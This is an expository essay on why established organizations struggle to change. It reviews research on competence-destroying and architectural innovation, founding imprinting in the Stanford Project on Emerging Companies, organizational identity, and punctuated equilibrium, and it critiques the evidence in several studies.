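Some new technologies build on what existing firms know, while others make that knowledge much less useful. In 1986, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson called these changes competence-enhancing and competence-destroying. They expected competence-destroying changes to bring in more new firms and drive out more existing ones. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* reports that they tested this on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers, and that the data supported their basic hypotheses. The airlines had no competence-destroying change, so the comparison depends on cement and minicomputers.

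In a follow-up study of cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, Anderson and Tushman examined what happened after a technological breakthrough. Unless patents were important, firms usually converged on a single standard design after a period of competing versions. Whether the breakthrough built on existing competences or destroyed them affected how long that period lasted and what type of firm introduced the standard. The original version of a breakthrough never became the standard, so an established firm that misses it may still have time to catch up.

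Some innovations hurt a firm even though they seem to build on what it knows. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) begins with two examples. Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors offered much smaller and more reliable copiers that required little new science. Xerox took almost eight years to introduce a competitive machine and lost half its market share in that time. At RCA, engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony, then small and fairly new, used such radios to enter the American market, and for many years it made them with technology licensed from RCA.

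Henderson and Clark explained such cases by distinguishing component knowledge, which concerns the parts of a product and the design ideas behind them, from architectural knowledge, which concerns how the parts fit and work together. An innovation can make one, both, or neither obsolete.

| Innovation | Ideas behind the parts | Links between the parts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incremental | Kept | Kept | A better blade for a ceiling fan |
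| Modular | Replaced | Kept | Digital instead of analogue dialling in a telephone |
| Architectural | Kept | Changed | A portable fan, for a company that makes ceiling fans |
| Radical | Replaced | Changed | Central air conditioning |

A company that makes ceiling fans knows blades and motors well. But a ceiling fan's motor sits behind insulation, while a portable fan's motor sits in the room, close to the blade, in a housing light enough to carry. If the company starts making portable fans, the size of the motor will affect the blade and the weight of the housing in ways that did not matter for ceiling fans.

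The way industries develop makes this hard for established firms to notice. Early car makers tried petrol, electric and steam engines, steering wheels and tillers, and wooden and metal bodies, so they had to learn how different parts could fit together. Once the industry had settled on a standard car, engineers stopped revisiting those choices and concentrated on improving the parts. Knowledge of how the parts fit together became embedded in routines, including who talks to whom and what information they pass on. In the fan company, the motor team may never have had a reason to discuss weight with the housing team. Managers are unlikely to see this separation as the problem because none of them decided on it.

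A radical innovation at least makes it obvious that the firm needs new skills. With an architectural innovation, most of what the firm knows is still useful, and its staff have to work out which part no longer is. The firms in the two opening cases went wrong at different stages. RCA at first declined to try, although it also struggled to match Sony later. Xerox tried for years and kept failing.

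Henderson and Clark's main study covered the makers of photolithographic alignment equipment, the machines that position circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It drew on published industry data and help from staff at five manufacturers, including Canon and Nikon. The industry had gone through several architectural innovations. Henderson and Clark concluded that these had made the established firms' architectural knowledge useless, and that the firms found this hard to recognize and correct.

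An established firm could also lose market share because it chooses to spend little on a new machine, since each one it sells replaces a sale of its old one. That would be a business decision, possibly a sensible one, rather than a rigidity. Henderson returned to the same industry in a later article, which AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation* describes as covering two competing theories of why established firms fail. Underinvestment means that the firm spends too little, and incompetence means that it gets poor results from what it spends, so a researcher needs figures for both spending and results to tell them apart. Managers may also have the skill and the money but not believe in the product, which is one side of the dispute over Polaroid and digital cameras.

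### Identifying a rigidity in advance

A core rigidity is a core capability that hinders a project. As with core and peripheral features, researchers have to decide whether they are looking at a capability or a rigidity before they know the outcome. Otherwise, if the electronic balance had sold well, they could have credited the same devotion to accuracy that they blamed for its poor sales.

Studying twenty projects in five firms gives some protection against this, because a researcher can see how the same capability performs across several projects. But all five firms had a distinctive strength. Weak companies also fail at new products, so showing that a strength caused a failure requires a comparison with companies that attempted the same product without that strength. Tushman and Anderson's data on new entrants come closer to providing this comparison, since entrants have no old competence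 to lose.

Researchers could use Henderson and Clark's categories to make predictions, because engineers can compare two designs before either has sold. But they warn that the categories are matters of degree, so a researcher who already knows that Xerox stumbled may judge the small copier to be a more architectural innovation than a researcher who doesn't know would. A fair test would ask engineers who don't know the outcomes to classify the designs.

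The four parts of a capability could be used for a similar test. Before the electronic balance project starts, a researcher could list the skills, equipment, approval rules and standards of good work it needs, note which of them conflict with the company's own, and predict where the project will run into trouble. Little later research has done this. AcaWiki counted nearly 3,000 citations of Leonard's article in its first 18 years and found that most authors cited it only as a reminder that capabilities have a bad side. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, likewise found that later studies tended to treat rigidities as simply the negative side of capabilities and paid little attention to the four parts.

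## The founding view: early choices that persist

Many of a company's skills, approval rules and standards of good work may date from its first few years. In the 1965 essay that described the liability of newness, Stinchcombe also observed that organizations of the same type keep features from the period in which the type arose. American university fraternities, for example, appeared in three waves. The first came in the 1840s, as liberal arts colleges in the North became more secular, and the second came in the South in the late 1860s. In the third, between 1900 and 1920, Black, Catholic and Jewish students set up fraternities that opposed discrimination. Fraternities from different waves still differ, even though they all now recruit from the same generation of students.

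Later researchers called this imprinting. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik (2013) defined it as a process in which an organization passes through a short period when its surroundings affect it unusually strongly, takes on features that reflect those surroundings, and keeps the features after the surroundings have changed a great deal. The last part is the hardest to establish. A bakery that opened with a wood-fired oven and still uses one is evidence of imprinting only if a gas oven would now suit it better.

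*Imprinting through inheritance*, a study of firms' family trees, found that conditions in an era strongly influenced how entrepreneurial the first generation of firms was. Those conditions had no influence on later generations, but each resembled the one before it. This suggests that a type of organization keeps the imprint of its period because older organizations pass it on to newer ones.

### The Stanford project

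Most later research concerns single organizations and treats founding as the sensitive period. The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) describes the project's sample of 173 young technology firms in Silicon Valley, most of them recruited in 1994 and 1995. The firms had at least ten employees and, with a few exceptions, were no more than ten years old. Because they shared a region and a sector, they all hired from much the same labour market. The sample could not include firms that had already closed, so it provides no evidence about founding choices that killed companies in their first years.

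The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a similar question about the present. They then coded the transcripts on three dimensions: what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would select them, and how it would control their work. Of the 36 possible combinations, five covered many of the answers, and the researchers called these blueprints. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) counts the blueprints in the 156 firms with both interviews.

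| Blueprint | What keeps staff | Basis for hiring | Control of work | Firms that began with it | Of these, same category at the later interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Colleagues and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | Fit with the culture | Colleagues and culture | 11 | 7 |
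| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | The boss's direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| None of the five | Various | Various | Various | 70 | 48 |

Founders seem to have borrowed these blueprints from places they knew. The star blueprint resembles academic science, and 42 per cent of the firms in medical technology and research began with it, compared with under 2 per cent of other firms. The commitment blueprint drew on the image of the family and the legend of Hewlett-Packard.

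The coding favoured the engineering blueprint, because the coders recorded its three elements (interesting work, skills and control by colleagues) unless a founder clearly preferred something else. Some of those 49 founders may therefore have had no definite model. A firm could also appear to have changed only because its chief executive spoke more clearly than its founder.

Of the 156 firms, 94 (60 per cent) were in the same category at both interviews. About 46 would have matched by chance if the chief executives' blueprints had been unrelated to the founders', so founding ideas did persist. But Hannan and colleagues also report that 49 per cent of the firms changed their blueprint, which is consistent with the first figure only if some firms in the last row moved from one unusual combination to another. A change in about half the firms within a few years is a lot for a feature that founding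 is supposed to fix. Bureaucracy grew the most, from 8 firms to 26.

Firms still led by a founder were also more likely to keep the blueprint. Among the firms that supplied data on staff turnover, 57 per cent of those led by a founder had kept it on all three dimensions (a footnote in *Labor Pains* gives 64 per cent), compared with about 23 per cent of those where someone else had taken over. In the founder-led firms the same person may have answered both questions, so some of this persistence may reflect founders describing their own opinions consistently.

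### What happened when the blueprint changed

Usable turnover figures came from 101 firms, which lost an average of 13 per cent of their staff a year. Baron and colleagues analysed the square root of the turnover rate, because a few firms had very high rates. Their simplest equation is

turnover = (2.594 + 0.66·n)²

where n is the number of dimensions on which the blueprint had changed. It gives a turnover rate of 6.7 per cent for a firm that had changed nothing and 20.9 per cent for one that had changed all three dimensions, a difference of 14 percentage points. Baron and colleagues put the difference at 3.92 points, but they squared the gap between the two roots when they should have subtracted one square from the other. Their own estimates therefore imply a much larger effect than they claimed. The association remained strong when they allowed for the firm's age, size and industry, among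 other things.

Most of the people who left seem to have been long-serving employees. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share who had arrived in the past six months was about 5 points higher. In the 54 firms with complete data, higher turnover was followed by slower revenue growth.

Baron and colleagues did not know when each firm had changed its blueprint, so they could not rule out that some firms had done so because staff were already leaving. They searched the interviews and found many remarks that changing the culture had been disruptive, but none that leaders had changed it in response to turnover. They nevertheless called their findings only suggestive.

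The 2006 study followed the firms to June 2001, after the interviews, so the order of events was clearer. It counted an acquisition as a failure only if press reports and analysts described the company as unsuccessful, which avoids the problem with Kelly and Amburgey's airlines. Of 154 firms, 28 failed. The failure rate was about three times as high among firms that had changed their blueprint as among otherwise similar firms that had not. Bringing in an outside chief executive without changing the blueprint made no detectable difference. Because so few firms failed, the estimate of the blueprint effect is imprecise, and the published figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about 1.2 to 9 times.

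No firm founded on the commitment blueprint failed, which Hannan and colleagues treat as a strong result. But there were only eleven such firms, and if each had run the average 18 per cent risk of failure, all eleven would still have survived about one time in nine.

### How an early choice lasts

A founder's choices can persist through hiring. Five engineers who start a company know how to find and judge a sixth, but they may not know how to assess a finance director. In *Founding the Future*, Beckman and Burton (2008) followed the top management teams of new firms from founding to initial public offering to learn whether firms acquire a standard set of managers as they mature or whether the result depends on how they started. The founders' previous experience predicted the backgrounds of later managers, and teams with narrow experience had trouble adding expertise that none of their members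 had.

Early arrangements can also become the default. Beckman and Burton found that firms starting with few specialized management positions were less likely to develop a full set later, regardless of who filled the positions. One founder in the Stanford project, who had worked for two large technology companies, made an employee handbook her first task as chief executive. She introduced written performance reviews in the first year, before the firm had fifty employees. Whether a firm starts with reviews or without them, anyone who later wanted to change that would have to argue for it.

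The best evidence for this mechanism is that the founder's blueprint predicted how many managers and administrators the Stanford firms had at the time of the interviews, while the current chief executive's blueprint did not. This is hard to explain if leaders shape the firm to suit their present ideas. It also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit what the firm had become, because then the chief executives' descriptions of the present should have predicted the number at least as well.

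Finally, founders may keep control and go on making the same choices. In *Strategic Change* (1989), part of his research on semiconductor companies, Warren Boeker found that a firm's characteristics at founding shaped its initial strategy by helping to create an internal consensus, and that later conditions affected how far that strategy persisted. A founder who stays can defend the consensus, as can early employees who remember why they agreed to it.

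These mechanisms should have different effects when people leave. Suppose a founder who always hired for cultural fit leaves after five years. If the practice depended on her authority, it should weaken as soon as a successor wants something else. If it depended on the people she hired, it should fade as they leave. At a departure rate of 13 per cent a year, 43 per cent of them would remain after six years. A practice built into interview forms and promotion rules could outlast them all. In the Stanford firms, the blueprint seems to have depended heavily on the founder's presence, but the number of administrators did not follow the current leader's ideas.

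### Imprinting or a good choice?

A founder's choice may also last because it is still right. Biotechnology firms depend on a few exceptional scientists, so a firm that began with the star blueprint and kept it for ten years may have had no reason to change. The higher failure rate after a change does not distinguish this explanation from imprinting, because abandoning a good model should do harm in either case.

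Firms that started badly are more informative, because if persistence only reflected good choices, a firm with an incoherent blueprint ought to gain by adopting a coherent one. In *Labor Pains*, firms that moved from an unusual combination to one of the five blueprints generally had higher turnover than those that kept theirs. The 2006 study looked for changes that improved a firm's results and found only one apparent case, in which firms that abandoned the star blueprint were more likely to go public. Both findings suggest that change harms firms even when the original choice was poor. However, the researchers divided a small sample very finely. For instance, the finding that leaving bureaucracy reduced turnover rests on a single firm.

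Another approach looks at conditions that founders did not choose and that have since disappeared. In *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, Marquis studied whether the environments in which American banks were founded explain how readily they bought other banks much later. He argued that banks founded where conditions encouraged coordination between units had developed a capability that continued to affect their behavior. If two banks face the same conditions today but behave differently because of conditions that ended decades ago, a good original choice does not explain the difference well. However, banks tend to stay where they started, and a region's economy may have kept some of its old character, so current conditions could account for some of the difference.

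Comparing early entrants to one industry reduces this problem. *The nature, sources, and consequences of firm differences in the early history* covers four early entrants to the semiconductor industry: Sprague Electric, Motorola, Shockley Semiconductor Laboratories and Fairchild Semiconductor. Their performance differed remarkably. The study attributes this to their technological goals and how well they linked research to manufacturing, and traces those differences to the firms' origins. It concludes that these origins had lasting effects because the firms could change only so much. The firms cannot all have chosen well, but with only four of them, it is hard to separate the effect of origins from differences in talent.

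A larger study of American semiconductor firms founded between 1978 and 1985, with sales figures for 92 of them, found that founding teams affected growth more than later chief executives did. According to AcaWiki's *Organizational growth*, the effects of the founding team and environment became stronger over time. This pattern may reflect strong imprinting, but a head start alone could also produce it. If one firm sells $2 million worth of chips in its first year and another sells $1 million, and both then grow by 30 per cent a year, the gap will be $3.7 million after five years, even if the founding teams no longer affect how either firm works.

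Founders' earlier careers might offer a better test. Burton (2001) asked in *The company they keep* why founders in the same setting adopt different employment models. Some may carry over a previous employer's model whether or not it suits the new business. Researchers could compare firms that make similar products but have founders from different employers. If the firms converge on whatever works best, founders' choices last only while they are useful. If a firm keeps its model even though rivals with other models have outperformed it for years, imprinting is the better explanation, provided its leaders could see the difference in performance.

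## The identity view: change as a threat to what the organization is

People may keep defending a founder's way of working because they have come to see it as part of what the organization is. They then judge a proposal by whether it suits an organization like theirs, and may reject it before anyone has estimated what it would cost or earn.

Stuart Albert and David Whetten introduced the idea of organizational identity in a 1985 book chapter. They described it as the sum of three types of claims, according to *Stuart Albert*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's page on his work: claims about an organization's central character, its distinctiveness from other organizations, and its continuity with its own past. A mountain rescue team, for instance, might claim that it exists to bring injured climbers down safely, that its members are volunteers, unlike ambulance crews, and that they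 have been volunteers since 1950. Buying new radios would contradict none of these claims, but paying the members would contradict the second and third, even if the team carried out the same rescues.

### Whose idea of the organization?

Much of the later research treats identity as what members believe. Hsu and Hannan (2005), in *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms*, objected that this leaves out regulators, investors and critics, who can constrain an organization more than its own staff do. They define identity as a set of codes, or rules about what an organization should be like, held by an audience. An audience is a group of people, inside or outside the organization, who take an interest in it and control something it needs. Audience members assume that the organization follows the codes until they learn otherwise, and think less of it when they find that it does not. In French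 gastronomy, for example, a restaurant following the codes of classical cuisine should have a very long menu and a chef who stays in the background as the owner's employee, while one following those of nouvelle cuisine should have a very short menu and put the chef at the centre.

Audiences can disagree about what is essential to an organization. The rescue team's members might think it must rely on volunteers, while its donors care only about how fast it reaches the injured. Paying the members would then cause resignations but not reduce donations. Hsu and Hannan expect an identity to last longest when every audience holds the same codes, because violating them then offends everyone.

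They also suggest that a change affects the core when it challenges a well-established identity. This is a third test, alongside Hannan and Freeman's four features and the later definition by cascade. It could help to settle whether the American liberal arts colleges that added vocational courses had changed their core, since a researcher could check whether guidebooks, donors and professors of the time still described them as liberal arts colleges. The identity and cascade tests classify Xerox's reorganization differently. Merging billing centres and regrouping sales staff caused havoc, but gave nobody reason to doubt that Xerox was still a copier company.

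### What members notice and what they think is their business

*Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of "The Digital Photography Company"* (Tripsas, 2009) examines the entire history of one company. Tripsas spent ten years working with it, according to *The Role of Identity in Organizational Evolution* in strategy+business. The promising start-up served only the digital photography market and nearly missed the chance to enter the wider market for digital storage. It went through a painful change of identity before a much larger competitor bought it.

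Tripsas calls a technology identity-challenging when it departs from what people expect of an organization with that identity, and she found two reasons such technologies are hard to exploit. First, members notice and interpret outside events in ways that fit the identity, so they may miss an opportunity. Staff who think of their employer as a photography company might read that office workers need somewhere to store their files and take it as news about another industry. Second, even after leaders see the opportunity and decide to pursue it, the identity is hard to change because it is tied to routines, procedures, and the beliefs of people outside the company. For instance, a shop that has always displayed the company's products beside the cameras may not know where to put one that is unrelated to photography.

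A technology can challenge an organization's identity without making any skill obsolete. The company's engineers might have been able to design general storage products, in which case Tushman and Anderson's distinction between competence-enhancing and competence-destroying changes would not have predicted trouble. Strong attachment to a product can cause the same trouble in a large firm, as it did at Intel with memory chips.

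Members may also see a problem clearly but consider it somebody else's job. Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich described such a case in *Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), a study of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey. In the 1980s, the Port Authority ran airports, bridges, tunnels, a Manhattan bus terminal and the World Trade Center, and growing numbers of homeless people took shelter in its buildings. According to a textbook published by Oklahoma State University, the managers and employees Dutton and Dukerich interviewed most often described the Port Authority as a technically expert professional organization.

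Managers at the Port Authority first left homelessness to the police. As the number of homeless people grew, they accepted that homelessness was a problem for the whole organization, but maintained that the Port Authority was not in the business of social services. Later it helped provide such services anyway, and then quietly tried to get other bodies to take responsibility. Dutton and Dukerich traced the early reluctance to members' idea of what the Port Authority was, and much of the later effort to their discomfort at how outsiders saw it. Identity therefore held back a response at first and later helped prompt one. A simpler possible explanation is that managers tried the cheapest measure first and moved on to more expensive ones as each proved inadequate.

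Nag, Corley and Gioia (2007), in *The intersection of organizational identity, knowledge, and practice*, studied a high-technology research and development organization that tried to become market-oriented. It used grafting, which means adding outside knowledge to what an organization already has, to bring in nontechnological knowledge. The transformation failed, which Nag and colleagues attributed to the way identity, knowledge and everyday practice were connected. Suppose that researchers think of their workplace as a laboratory. When a newly hired marketing specialist tells them what customers want, they treat this as opinion and choose their next projects as they always have, so the organization pays for commercial knowledge it doesn't use.

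If the only obstacle had been a lack of commercial skill, bringing in that skill should have removed most of the obstacle. The failure is therefore some evidence that identity matters separately from capability. But the added knowledge may have been poor or insufficient, or the researchers may have been protecting their budgets. The two views also overlap, because Leonard counted respecting one kind of knowledge more than another as part of a capability.

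### Identity inferred after the event

In studies like these, researchers usually infer an organization's identity from the same events they then use that identity to explain. A Port Authority manager who said that it was not in the business of social services might have been giving the reason for inaction or defending a decision based on cost. If the organization later provides the services, an observer can conclude that its identity was flexible. An explanation based on identity can therefore be made to fit any outcome as easily as one based on core features or core rigidities.

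Researchers also tend to study organizations where people were already arguing about identity, rather than those that entered a new business without anyone asking whether it suited them. The cases therefore show how identity can hinder change, but not how often it does so or how much it matters compared with other obstacles. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Escaping the Identity Trap* goes further, arguing that the usual explanations for failed transformations, including sunk costs, routines, core competences and politics, all overlook identity, which can be "the primary constraint". Ranking identity above the others would require comparing organizations that have similar costs, routines and politics but different identities, and three separate case studies don't allow that comparison.

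Descriptions written before the outcome was known would be better evidence. A researcher who spends ten years with a company, as Tripsas did, can record how its staff describe it before a new technology appears. Hsu and Hannan recommend using documents from the period and choosing the audience to suit the question. To learn how identity affects recruitment, for example, a researcher could read the company's recruitment materials and careers pages. The researcher could then check whether managers ignored opportunities that conflicted with the earlier descriptions more often than others of similar commercial value.

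### The penalty for not fitting a category

Outsiders often sort organizations into categories before they compare them. In Hsu and Hannan's two-step account, an audience first decides whether an organization is, say, an investment bank or a museum, and then judges the quality of those that pass. An organization that fails the first step may get no further attention, however good its work is.

Zuckerman (1999), in *The Categorical Imperative*, looked for a penalty of this kind in the American stock market between 1985 and 1994. Securities analysts specialize by industry, and investors use their reports to value companies. If the analysts who follow car makers cover a company, they evidently regard it as a car maker. Zuckerman compared firms' industries with those of the analysts who covered them, and reported that a firm's shares traded at a discount when specialists in its industries did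 not cover it. A company with interests in cars, semiconductors and paper might suffer this discount because each group of analysts understood only part of it.

Hsu and Hannan cited this result to show that organizations lose value when important evaluators cannot categorize them. But Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of the original paper's three sets of results. Using data that Zuckerman shared, they found evidence that the discrepancies came from a coding error in the original and differences between sets of analyst data. When they repeated the analysis under a wide range of plausible assumptions and for a later period, the results were not robust. They concluded that there was too little evidence to advise firms to seek coverage from specialist analysts. Other audiences may still penalize misfits, but the best-known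 statistical evidence for the penalty is weak.

Even if the original result were sound, it would apply to organizations that fit no category well, some of which may have been that way since their founding. A firm that switched entirely from making cars to making semiconductors would lose one group of analysts and gain another. Any penalty would last only from when the first group lost interest until the second accepted the firm. The danger in Hannan and Freeman's theory of reorganization is also temporary, but it comes from disruption inside the organization rather than confusion among outsiders.

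The young technology firms in the Stanford project offer more direct evidence about change. Firms that changed their employment blueprint lost more staff and failed more often than those that did not, and their market value grew by about 5 percentage points a month less. If that gap lasted a year, a firm that changed would end up worth only a little over half as much as one that started at the same value and did not change. Hsu and Hannan interpret these losses as a penalty from an internal audience. Engineers had joined on one understanding of how the firm would treat them, and some left or lost commitment when its leaders abandoned it.

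New routines could cause such losses even if no employee felt that the firm had betrayed its identity. Hannan and colleagues could answer that bringing in an outside chief executive also disrupts a firm but did less damage than changing the blueprint. They had expected this difference because the blueprint is tied more closely to a firm's identity. However, a new blueprint also changes how a firm hires, keeps and supervises everyone, whereas a new chief executive may leave most people's work as it was. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of identity from the effect of the amount of disruption.

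### Why specialists may pay more

Hsu and Hannan expect the penalty to fall more heavily on specialists. They compare two consulting companies. Accenture advised on finance, strategy, information technology and much else, while Mercer concentrated on human resources. If both moved into a new kind of consulting, clients would be less surprised by Accenture, whose consultants they already think of as adaptable, than by Mercer, of which they have firmer expectations. But a specialized identity like Mercer's attracts more recognition and endorsement in its own field.

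Moral or religious commitments should produce a similar trade-off. Brigham Young University's association with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints presumably brings it strong support from church members and puts off many other people. Hsu and Hannan expect such identities to be especially persistent because supporters would severely punish any departure from them. They offered these claims as subjects for research, so the argument that specialists face larger penalties for changing rests here on reasoning and examples, not on measurements of those penalties.

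### Keeping the label and changing the meaning

Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000), in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, disputed that identity endures, arguing that it is fairly fluid because members' idea of their organization and outsiders' image of it continually influence each other. Members who learn that outsiders see the organization differently may reconsider what it is. They often keep the familiar labels, which preserves a sense of continuity, while the meaning of the labels shifts. The members of the rescue team, for example, might first claim travel expenses, then accept payment for training days, and eventually receive a fee for each night on call. They could call themselves volunteers throughout, even though the word would no longer mean that they worked unpaid.

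Gioia and colleagues called this adaptive instability because they thought it helps an organization change instead of destabilizing it. Their position is closer to Albert and Whetten's than it first appears. Members can keep claiming continuity even when what they do changes a great deal, so they may sincerely believe that their identity endures while an observer sees it shifting. How far a meaning can move before somebody objects is still in dispute. The wording of the label also matters. "The digital photography company" names a product and leaves little room for storage devices unrelated to photographs, whereas "volunteer" can cover several arrangements.

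Hsu and Hannan, drawing on research by Bill McEvily and Paul Ingram, describe how American food cooperatives kept their label through two such shifts. European immigrants founded the first cooperatives in the late nineteenth century, and members shared the work and the decisions. Over time the cooperatives gave less weight to these ideals, introduced hierarchies like those of ordinary supermarkets, and became known mainly for natural foods. When large commercial chains also began to sell natural foods, the cooperatives responded by stressing their original values again, while also joining federations that gave them some of a chain's purchasing advantages.

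Reinterpretation can still be too slow for a market that changes quickly, and outsiders may refuse to accept the new meaning. American microbreweries must use traditional ingredients and handcrafted methods, and a close-knit community of enthusiasts seeks out companies that claim the name falsely. These enthusiasts would probably treat a microbrewery that gradually moved to mass production the same way, even if its staff had come to see a microbrewery as any company that made interesting beer.

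## The episodic view: long stability broken by short upheavals

According to the episodic view, organizations alter their core mainly in short upheavals, and gradual change like the decades-long drift of American food cooperatives from their founding ideals is rare. Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli set out this model in 1985. It is usually called punctuated equilibrium, a term from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for long periods and that new ones appear in bursts.

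### Why partial change fails

Tushman and Romanelli argued that an organization's strategy, structure, distribution of power and control systems support one another. Suppose a furniture maker that has always sold through independent dealers decides to sell online as well. Its regional offices serve the dealers, its sales director owes his influence to them, and its managers earn bonuses on dealers' orders. The managers therefore steer customers to the dealers, and the director opposes spending on the website. After a year of poor online sales, the board closes the site. The new strategy fails because the company's structure, distribution of power and control systems still favor selling through dealers.

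An invented example shows when this argument holds. The company earns 10 a year with all four elements in their old form. Each element it converts adds 1 to its annual earnings, but every pair of one old and one new element reduces them.

| Elements converted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mismatched pairs | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Yearly earnings if each mismatch costs 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
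| Yearly earnings if each mismatch costs 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 | 11 | 12.25 | 14 |

If each mismatch costs 1, a company that converts one element a year earns 40 over four years, the same as if it had changed nothing. It may not finish, because earnings drop in the first year and the board can restore them by reversing the change. Converting everything at once earns 50 over the same period, even after losing 6 to disruption in the first year. If each mismatch costs only 0.25, every step raises earnings, and the gradual route earns 47.5. The case for an upheaval therefore depends on how tightly the elements constrain one another.

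Hannan and colleagues' model of cascades also starts from interdependence, but there a partial change spreads because departments adjust to the new rule. In Tushman and Romanelli's model, the rest of the organization undoes the change. Both can happen, since a head office can force departments to follow a new rule, but a department that changes by itself may have to give way.

*A Model of Organizational Change* (Frechette and Spital, 1991) quotes Tushman and co-authors as writing that good results reinforce the existing strategy, systems and structures, and that the forces for stability grow the longer success lasts. If the environment then changes, the consistency that made the organization successful may cause it to fail. This resembles Leonard's account of core rigidities, but it applies to the whole organization, while her evidence came from individual projects.

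### Minicomputer makers and banks

In *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, Romanelli and Tushman (1994) tested the model on American minicomputer producers. A large majority of the transformations they identified happened through rapid, discontinuous change in most or all areas of activity. Small changes in strategy, structure and the distribution of power did not accumulate into a transformation. Major changes in the environment and the arrival of a new chief executive both influenced whether a transformation took place.

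The first result describes how transformations happened, but it does not show that gradual attempts fail. If 45 of 90 companies completed a rapid transformation, and all ten that attempted a gradual one succeeded, rapid change would account for 45 of the 55 completed transformations, or 82 per cent, even though the gradual method worked twice as often. The second result is closer to the evidence required to support the theory because it concerns the outcomes of small changes, but it depends on how "small" is defined.

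Eleven years later, Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, wrote that no other large study over time had tested the central claim. They repeated the test on 50 American bank holding companies between 1975 and 1995, choosing banking because it was less turbulent than minicomputers. Rapid and gradual transformation were both common. The claim that organizations can transform themselves only through upheaval therefore did not hold for banks. Rapid transformation also made no significant difference to a bank's later performance, which counts against the idea that it is the better method. (Whether upheavals raise the death rate is a separate question.)

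Even if nearly all transformations in an industry were rapid, interlocking elements might not be the reason. *An Organizational Learning Model of Convergence and Reorientation* describes a simulated population of organizations that learn from experience, and argues that this learning can explain both long stability and sudden change. A competency trap could have a similar result. An organization may keep improving a practised method until something exposes its weakness, then abandon it all at once.

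Sastry (1997) simulated the conventional theory in *Problems and Paradoxes in a Model of Punctuated Organizational-Change* and found that, under a wide range of conditions, organizations appeared to fail after reorienting themselves. This could happen to the furniture maker, which earns 8 instead of 10 in the year of its upheaval even though it has made the right choice. A board that treats falling earnings as a reason to change course might start another upheaval before the first has had time to raise earnings. One of Sastry's remedies was to add a routine for monitoring whether the organization suits its environment. The furniture maker's board could then consider whether customers were moving online, as well as that year's earnings.

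In *Dynamics of Organizational Change*, Pala and Vennix discuss shortcomings in Sastry's model and in Frechette and Spital's, and offer a third that they consider truer to Tushman and Romanelli's theory. The theory as originally written seems to leave a good deal open about what happens during and after an upheaval.

### Crises, shocks and new leaders

If the parts of an organization hold one another in place, something has to overcome their resistance. Supporters of the model usually point to a performance crisis, an outside shock or a new leader. A crisis discredits the existing arrangements and the people who defend them. An outside shock, such as a new law or technology, can make several parts unsuitable at once. A new leader, especially one from another company, has no past decisions to defend and owes less to the people who benefit from the existing arrangements.

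There is better evidence that shocks and new leaders trigger transformation than that crises do. Among the banks, major regulatory changes and the appointment of a top executive with no previous connection to the company made rapid transformation more likely. But severe declines in performance made it less likely, contrary to the crisis argument. A bank in serious trouble may lack the money to reorganize, much as expensive credit seems to have held back the Toronto day care centres. It may also fail or find a buyer before it can transform.

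A crisis could still matter indirectly if it leads a board to replace the chief executive. A statistical analysis that includes both events might then attribute the whole effect to the new leader. A board may also have decided on a transformation before hiring an outsider to carry it out, making the appointment an early step in the change and not its cause. To separate the new leader's effect from that of the board's earlier decision, researchers could study unplanned successions, such as those after a sudden death.

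If researchers record a change in the distribution of power whenever several senior executives leave, a new chief executive who brings in a new team automatically produces one of the changes the study is trying to explain. This problem does not arise for the Stanford firms, because their employment blueprints do not include who holds senior posts. Those firms were much less likely to keep their original blueprint once someone other than a founder was in charge, which fits the view that new leaders make core change easier.

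### Change on a schedule

Groups can reorganize without a crisis or a new leader. In 1988 Connie Gersick reported that project teams kept to their first approach until about halfway through their allotted time and then reorganized their work. A team with eight weeks to design an advertising campaign, for example, might follow its opening plan for four weeks and then discard much of it. The midpoint is a natural moment for members to compare the time they have used with the work they have finished.

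Gersick published a general account of punctuated equilibrium in 1991, but the idea is not easy to extend from project teams to whole organizations. A company has no agreed end date and so no midpoint, and its members can put off a difficult decision for years. It would need some other source of urgency, such as an expiring patent or a large loan.

Managers can also set their own schedule. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, studied computer firms that changed continuously and found that the successful ones moved from one project to the next at regular intervals. These firms also ran many inexpensive tests of ideas about the future, for instance through experimental products and alliances with other companies. They had enough structure to prevent chaos but not so much that nothing could change. The furniture maker's figures suggest why this might work. When an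 organization's parts are only loosely connected, each mismatch does little harm, so the organization can change one part at a time.

Brown and Eisenhardt cited Hewlett-Packard as a company that had changed this way, moving from instruments into computers through a succession of new products without an abrupt break. This is a stronger counterexample to Tushman and Romanelli's model than a firm that keeps improving the same product, because Hewlett-Packard ended up in a different business. The model allows for any number of small adjustments between upheavals, so frequent product launches alone would not contradict it.

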